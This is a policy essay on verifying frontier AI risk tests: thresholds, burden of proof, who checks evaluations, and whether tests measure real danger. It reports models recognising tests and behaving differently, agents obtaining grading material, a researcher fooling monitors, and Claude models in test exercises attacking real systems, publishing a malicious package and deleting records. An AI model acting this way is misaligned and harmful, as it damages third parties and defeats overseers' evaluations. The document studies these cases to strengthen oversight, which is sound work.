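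A simple calculation supports him. If one team in 50 has the right mix of skills to get specialist-level work out of a model, a trial with 16 teams would include no such team 72% of the time (0.98^16), and its results would look like another modest improvement. A team with good judgement might have that mix, since the model's remaining weaknesses are largely in judgement. In the September tests, red-teamers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors, which offers some support for this idea.

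Human trials are too expensive to run with thousands of people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic's verdict on that earlier model but noted that the verdict may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated chemical weapons. On a scale of 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, two of the three considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0, so an average of their scores would mean very little.

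A jump in ability may also be especially hard to spot in biology. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from SecureBio, which develops biological tests for AI models, argues that the warning signs for hacking were relatively clear because the threshold was better defined and experts could watch models pass successive milestones. SecureBio considers biological ability harder to observe and measure.

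### Should developers choose?

A good reason to let developers write the thresholds is that tests quickly become outdated. Anthropic considers a model's ability notable if it scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The company also plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. If a legislature had written these tests and marks into a statute, developers would be spending money on tests that no longer distinguish between models.

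Developers also know more than officials about what their models can do, and they can act before anyone has proved that a model meets a threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but still restricted the public version's help with biology research that could also serve weapons makers. A law that mandated safeguards only above a fixed score would not have required this restriction.

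An obvious objection is that a company with a model to sell can change the threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2. Before May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, the old wording concerned moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new wording took effect on 26 May. Anthropic said it would "better track the threat model of concern" and, according to ConductAtlas, called the change a clarification.

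The change may have affected the outcome. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but didn't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). "Significant uplift" sounds as if it would have met the threshold under the old wording. The company may have had sound scientific reasons for the change, since the earlier phrase was vague enough to cover a good search engine. But it made the change two days before publishing the system card for a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, and outsiders can't tell whether the correction was justified or just convenient.

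In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that the main danger is models replacing scarce experts, but he worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He expects laboratories to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold even when it hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both made good release decisions so far, but he would like companies to honour thresholds even when they seem not to matter, because a commitment made in advance is supposed to hold under pressure to release. He doesn't want to forbid companies from relaxing a rule, since nobody would then write a strict one.

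Self-assessment has other weaknesses. The company that sets the mark also decides how much effort to put into eliciting the model's abilities. In one task on designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50. The outside review estimated that the human competitors had two to ten times the resources, so the model may have scored below its real ability. A company's evidence may also fail to support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, non-public material for a review of its February report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research.

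A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise little. If Heron's developer commits to withholding any model that takes over 20 computers in ten attempts, an inspector can tell when it breaks that commitment. A competitor that promises "appropriate safeguards where capabilities warrant" takes almost no legal risk. California's approach therefore puts the most precise companies at a disadvantage, unless customers or investors reward precision. The EU requires measurable tiers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

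A government could let developers choose the threshold but require them to do so before the final tests. The company would file the tests it will run, the number of trials and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. It could revise these for its next model but not for the one under test. This would answer Mowshowitz's question about the missing number, and it would be a small burden on a company acting in good faith. It wouldn't stop a company from choosing an easy threshold, though the regulator could compare filings and ask why one company's was so much lower.

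### Which side bears the doubt

A government or developer can err by releasing a dangerous system or by holding back a safe one. For a given amount of testing, a stricter pass mark makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Suppose China wanted a chatbot with a true rate of only 90% to pass no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the pass mark would have to rise to about 916 acceptable answers, and a chatbot with a true rate of 91% would then fail nearly three times in four.

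Blocking safe uses hinders legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but presumably far more often for biologists than for most people. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

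How much doubt a government should tolerate depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. If it is 200 times as bad, release makes sense only when the probability of danger is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. For a chatbot that might be rude, the two errors are closer in harm, so a government can accept far more doubt. Any pass mark implies such a ratio, even though the ratios are guesses that people will dispute.

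Test evidence is often inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof. In its original test, Heron complied with one harmful request out of 200. If the company has to prove with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, Heron fails, because one lapse in 200 is compatible with a rate as high as 2.35%. To pass, it would need about 470 requests in total with only that one lapse. If the ministry instead has to prove that the rate is above 1%, the same result passes easily, because the ministry can block Heron only if it lapses at least six times in 200.

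Putting the burden of proof on the company encourages more testing, because a company that wants to sell its model will pay for it. If the ministry bears the burden, the company gains from a small, vague test. But for some dangers no affordable amount of testing would be enough, so a strict burden on the company would amount to a ban.

Without a rule for uncertain results, developers decide for themselves how to treat them, and they don't always do it in the same way. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, so it "conservatively" treated the model as if it had and applied the matching safeguards. It also admitted some uncertainty about CB-2, but decided that the model had not reached that threshold. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation.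 Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people, and released the model. These choices may all be right, but a regulator could not have predicted them from the thresholds alone.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a proposal on LessWrong, starts from the same observation that companies already add protections in the grey area below a threshold. It would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. A directive could attach a modest duty to each level, such as more testing or tighter access, so that an uncertain result would no longer force a choice between full release and none. Someone would still have to decide what happens when it is unclear whether a model has reached a warning level, but a mistake there would have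 smaller consequences.

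## Checking that the tests were properly run

When Heron's developer reports one lapse in 200 requests, the ministry still has to find out whether the testers used the right version of the model, sent every request and counted correctly. The ministry's chance of catching a mistake depends largely on who does the checking, and governments have four main options.

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | Who pays | How an error comes to light |
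|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests and reports to officials | The report, plus any records officials can demand | The developer | Officials study the records, an employee speaks up, or someone repeats the test after release |
| The developer hires an outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | The developer | The evaluator gets different results and is free to say so |
| A government body tests | Whatever the developer hands over or the law compels | Taxpayers | The developer disputes the result, or outsiders find the mistake in a published report |
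| An independent assessor tests and an agency decides | Whatever the agency requires | The agency or the developer | The agency questions the assessor's report or has someone else repeat the work |

The EU Code of Practice leaves most testing to developers, who know their models best and can start early, but a summary of their results can hide simple mistakes. Suppose the software that scores Heron's answers counts a crashed reply as a refusal, and one reply in ten crashes. The Code requires five random examples from each evaluation, and these would include a crashed reply only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5).

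An outside evaluator can contradict a developer in public, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) also lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and describes an exercise in which a researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Evaluators could not have found this weakness from benchmark scores, because finding it took access to the monitoring systems. They usually depend on developers for such access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. A developer that pays for an evaluation can also choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

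A government body doesn't need the developer's money and may know about secret attack methods. But in the United States and Britain, it relies on developers to volunteer their models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation. Government testers also make mistakes, and few people could notice those mistakes if the results stayed secret.

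With an independent assessor, the people who run the test don't decide what happens to the model. This is slower because two organisations have to understand the same evidence.

### What a checker needs

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in detail how a government team tests a model. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CAISI tested it after release, but a pre-release review would need most of the same things.

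The checker needs to test the version that customers will get, and a model can exist in several versions even after training ends. Developers often round the numbers in a model's weights to save memory, which can make its answers slightly worse. CAISI tested a rounded version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to be serving it to users. It then reproduced Z.ai's reported results on two benchmarks to check that neither rounding nor a setup mistake had distorted the scores.

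With a closed model, an inspector usually sends questions to a server and can't see which model answers them. The developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights at the time of the test, and the inspector could compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale. The fingerprints would differ if the developer had changed even one weight. But the inspector would need access to the developer's servers, and would have to compare filters and standing instructions separately because they aren't part of the weights.

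Testers also need access to the model with and without its safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models' abilities with their outer filters off and their safeguards with the filters on, as the public would find them. It did not remove the refusals trained into the models. An attacker who removed these refusals might find greater abilities in a model than CAISI did, and anyone can try this on a model with open weights.

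Poor elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai had reason to share the prompt because it presumably wanted high scores in mathematics. A developer facing a hacking test would usually prefer a low score, because a high one brings extra scrutiny. The checker could ask for the developer's internal scores on similar tasks and investigate if the checker's own scores were much lower.

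Logs show how a model earned its score. They should record every prompt, answer and action, including those from failed runs that someone might want to leave out. For example, an agent may solve a hacking task by finding the solution online, which the score alone wouldn't reveal. NIST describes tools that CAISI built to search transcripts for this kind of cheating. A checker also has to confirm that the test itself was intact, because in July 2026 agents under evaluation obtained material used to grade them. eWeek reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions that month in 122 test runs of agents powered by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

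Test material needs to be kept from the developer. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private CAISI benchmark the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6. The gap may be due to answers to public benchmarks leaking into the training data, though the private benchmark also used different tasks.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, which kept the test questions from Z.ai. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, where a developer might be able to save the questions unless an agreement or the service's design prevented it. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a sequestered environment that addresses this problem for NIST's new programme. Developers worry about the opposite risk, that an evaluator with deep access could leak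 the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has matched types of outside access to the security risks they create and to ways of reducing those risks.

### What fits into 30 days

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later. The assessment covered nine capability benchmarks, attempts to hijack the model when it acts as an agent, and tests of its safeguards. It also includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it at least nine days after its cover date.

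CAISI could download the weights without negotiating with anyone, and it didn't have to wait for Z.ai to fix anything. A pre-release review may lack these advantages. NIST announced in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but did not say how long they took.

Running the tests can take less time than working out what happened. The British institute did its 122 runs in four days. Outside evaluators needed about six weeks to publish their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

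A review of Heron might take 30 days: three to set up access and reproduce the developer's scores, ten to test the model's abilities, six to attack its safeguards, six to read the logs and five to write the report. If the developer changed the filters on day 20, the testers would have to repeat most of the work on safeguards and cut something else. They would have no time to recruit people for a human uplift study.

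The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and that a fix takes time even when they agree. So 30 days is probably enough to run established tests on a finished model, but not to design new ones or check a difficult fix. Testers could prepare on an earlier version of Heron, as long as they repeated the important tests on the final one.

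### CAISI's agreements and the halt in publication

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

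On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Staff from across the government may join the evaluations, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. As far as outsiders know, the agreements don't require anyone to publish the results, and neither did the original 2024 versions.

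Five weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave it. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

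On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He supported a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked only that CAISI continue its work and that the White House let it publish "to the extent possible".

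The pause, if the Journal described it correctly, did not stop all publication. In July, CAISI released the GLM-5.2 assessment and a joint study with Britain, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.3 and issued draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

All the model assessments NIST has listed since June are of Chinese models. This is consistent with a halt that applies only to American models, but confidentiality terms or a preference for studying competitors could also explain it. Some results for American models still appear as comparisons. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on a benchmark of building software exploits, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. But such a comparison gives readers much less information than a full report would about how well the American model's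 safeguards held up.

Secrecy can be sensible when attackers could learn something from a report, but it also removes a check on the government's work. Anyone can read that CAISI tested a rounded version of GLM-5.2 and argue that it should have tested the full one. If CAISI made a similar choice in a secret review of an American model, only the developer and a few officials could object.

### Who has the staff to do it

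The order gives the NSA the central role in classified testing. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models". DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a model inside a government system, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these arrangements would let the NSA switch off safeguards or keep its test questions private. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

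The Brennan Center reports that the NSA has escaped the worst budget cuts, but that a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025 could make it harder for the agency to coordinate the work. CISA is in much worse shape, having lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA's director is one of the officials the NSA must consult about covered models, but CISA is poorly placed to question the NSA's findings if it can't run the model itself.

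CAISI has testing experience but has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who became director in the spring, was reportedly pushed out after four days, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026).

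By October, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, attributes the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might speed up decisions, but it would also put the people in charge of testing directly under the officials who make AI policy, which would make unwelcome results harder to report.

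NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of possible national security risks, while the NSA works on the classified benchmark. However, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. If CAISI and the NSA both test Heron for hacking ability and get different results, the NSA's result determines whether Heron is covered, because the order, as usually read, gives that decision to the NSA Director.

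### Should the NSA apply its own standard?

Developers and members of Congress have little information about how anyone will check the NSA's work. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that a White House official in early August gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report results. On the same day, five Democratic senators asked which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

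The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that the order lets the NSA Director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. The paper contends that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors.

This slightly overstates the NSA's power. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* interprets the order to mean that three departments set the threshold together and the NSA Director then designates the models. But the NSA acts for one of those departments and helps build the benchmark, so it would still judge models by a standard it helped write.

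Suppose the benchmark has 20 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 12. A bug crashes five tasks, and the software counts them as failures. Heron solves ten of the other 15, so the NSA concludes that it isn't covered, although at the same rate it would have solved about 13 of the 20. The staff who wrote the software may see no reason to doubt the result, but an assessor who reran the tasks would probably notice the crashes.

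Critics have mostly worried about the opposite error, in which the NSA wrongly designates a model. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest". A right to contest the result would help a developer whose model was wrongly designated. It would not address the crashed tasks, because Heron's developer would have no reason to contest a mistake in its favor.

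The NSA also has its own interest in a lower threshold, which would cover more models and could give the agency early access to them. According to a New York Times report cited by DiMolfetta, the agency already uses a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate the model's ability to find weaknesses in foreign ones. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced the threshold, but outsiders can't rule it out.

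The Federation would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the models. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work. Federal agencies with security clearance would make the final decision.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. In the traditional procedure, a cloud company hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service against published security requirements. Officials read the assessor's report and decide whether to authorise the service.

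The Federation's version removes the developer's payment, which is an improvement. But the centres would depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. A cloud company can also check its assessor's findings against the published requirements, whereas Heron's developer couldn't check them against a classified benchmark.

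The Federation accepts that another organisation would add time and expense. It considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. These resources would shorten the preparations, but each review would still involve a handover and a second reading. If a centre took 22 days, as CAISI apparently did with GLM-5.2, the agencies would have eight days left to question the report and reach a decision.

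The risk of leaks would also rise slightly. The centres can handle classified work, but every extra organisation with access to an unreleased model or the benchmark is another place it could leak from. The public would see no more than before unless the government published some of the findings.

A centre could reduce the work by repeating only some of the NSA's reviews, after the 30 days if necessary. If it repeated one in five, chosen at random, and always recognised the bug in the example, there would be about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of the bug going unnoticed through ten reviews. Most developers would face no extra delay, but the centre might not discover a mistake about Heron until after Heron was on sale.

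## Checking that the tests measure the danger

To learn how much danger Heron's scores on the NSA's tests represent, the government has to validate the tests by checking each step of the reasoning that connects a score with harm. Rerunning the tests wouldn't be enough, even if a second team got exactly the same scores.

Suppose Heron takes over the mock hospital network. The testers infer that it could take over a real one, that criminals with access to Heron would manage to use it that way, and that patients would suffer as a result. Each inference can make Heron look more or less dangerous than it is.

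| Inference | The test overstates the danger if | The test understates the danger if |
|---|---|---|
| From score to ability in realistic conditions | Heron learned the answers in training, or nobody defends the mock network | Heron had poor tools or too few attempts |
| From ability to use by an attacker | Criminals can't get Heron to help, or can't follow its advice | Criminals find a better way of using Heron than the testers did |
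| From use to harm | Hospitals have repaired the flaws or can work from backups | Hundreds of hospitals run the same software, so one attack works on all of them |

For malfunctions, which can happen without an attacker, the testers infer from Heron's behaviour in a test how it will behave in ordinary work, and then how much damage that behaviour would do.

### From hacking scores to hacking ability

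OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", by what a model can do in the real world. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. No benchmark measures that ability directly, so the company had to rely on several kinds of evidence when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

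Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To check for memorised answers, OpenAI repeated the exercise with 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that were too recent to be in the training data. Astra again did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the score, though attacking a browser engine is only one part of attacking an organisation.

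An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and a model can improve at one without improving much at the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated the two in a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

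Epoch knew of no flaw-finding benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models, so it looked at real-world results. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

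Epoch concludes that it is unclear how much the model helps find flaws in practice, and that the model's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. The curl result is ambiguous because a thoroughly searched library may have few flaws left to find. A model that only makes it easier to exploit flaws is still dangerous, because attackers can use flaws that others have made public but hospitals haven't yet repaired.

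Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model on simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. However, the networks had no security staff to respond to intrusions, and the institute didn't lower a model's score for setting off alarms, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The simulation may still be realistic enough for a hospital where nobody monitors the network.

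### From ability to use: a laboratory trial

To do damage with a capable model, an amateur must get useful help from it and then act on that help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The five tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced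 them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

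In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. If the models had doubled the odds of completing those tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 300 people in each group, according to a rough calculation.

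The result does show a gap between benchmark scores and practical help. The models had outscored experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because a laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

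The trial provides a baseline for later models rather than an estimate of their effects. Most of the sessions took place before GPT-5 came out, and a model that gets the sequences right would remove one of the obstacles, though it might help less with a beginner's poor manual skills. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. It included no experts, so it provides little evidence about thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns replacing scarce specialists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

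### Models that recognise a test

A hacking test can go wrong if the model is weaker or stronger than it looks. A test of behaviour can also go wrong if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. Because the models were asked directly, these figures don't show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested.

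Developers' own documents have some evidence on whether models recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, up from 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, it did so in 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that a study of the model's internal workings found signs of such awareness in about 29% of audit transcripts.

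Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises the conflicting studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found limited effects on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that they reduced covert misbehaviour. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so a developer can't use someone else's study to correct its own results.

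Deleting the statements may not solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. After they suppressed every mention of testing, a difference of 7% remained in one model and 65% in a smaller one. Anthropic has tried intervening in a model's internal workings instead. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one internal signal of test awareness led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", so the model's ordinary test results had somewhat understated its misaligned behavior.

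OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's good results. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but Astra's reasoning also mentioned testing more often, in 9.6% of tasks against 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness doesn't account for the improvement. Astra may still have recognised tests without saying so, and the same system card reports that its reasoning has become less informative about misbehaviour than Sol's.

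### A simulation connected to the internet

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, Claude models behaved badly in tests that their designers believed were isolated from the outside world. The more common concern is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to retrieve secret information from a target computer. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside company had left a connection open by mistake when it set up the environment. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to get into a security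 firm's database.

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers had replayed the incident from various points, editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the model's behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

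Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It also had difficulty finding the affected tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it thought might involve internet access, and later discovered that it had missed some, including those containing the fourth incident.

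Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true this time. The simulation therefore can't show whether they would stop in a real network, which Anthropic most needed to know.

Small details of the setup can change such results greatly. In a similar simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the harmful behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled it out. To predict real behaviour, testers need to know how carefully customers word their instructions.

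### The model and the product

Customers use a model as part of a product that also has filters, standing instructions, tools and sometimes other agents. Each of these can make a score from testing the model alone misleading.

Filters usually reduce the danger, though unevenly. Anthropic ran the records of its first three incidents through its product safeguards. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A separate check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of an internal research model's actions, perhaps because that model's attack looked more like an ordinary exercise.

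Test results also depend on a model's standing instructions. In OpenAI's tests of office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, but in 8.0% when it had the default instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation. The same instructions reduced Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so a regulator couldn't assume that a safeguard would help every model equally.

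Better tools can raise a model's score, and customers may have better tools than the testers did. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning, with the benchmark's standard software, and 99.9% with software from OpenAI that let the model reuse its earlier reasoning.

A test of one agent may also miss what happens when several interact. OpenAI put models in a simulation with a message board full of improper instructions from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements don't cover agents working together for the same user, which it had already seen internally.

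Finally, developers keep changing their models, whether or not the law then requires a new review. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 because the testers had used an earlier version with the same name. Mythos 5 also existed in two versions, only one of which had been trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. Anthropic chose the version without this training because its tests showed only a small difference and staff found that version more usable. The company now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. Testers should at least state which version, filters, instructions and tools each result applies to.

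### Ways to validate a test

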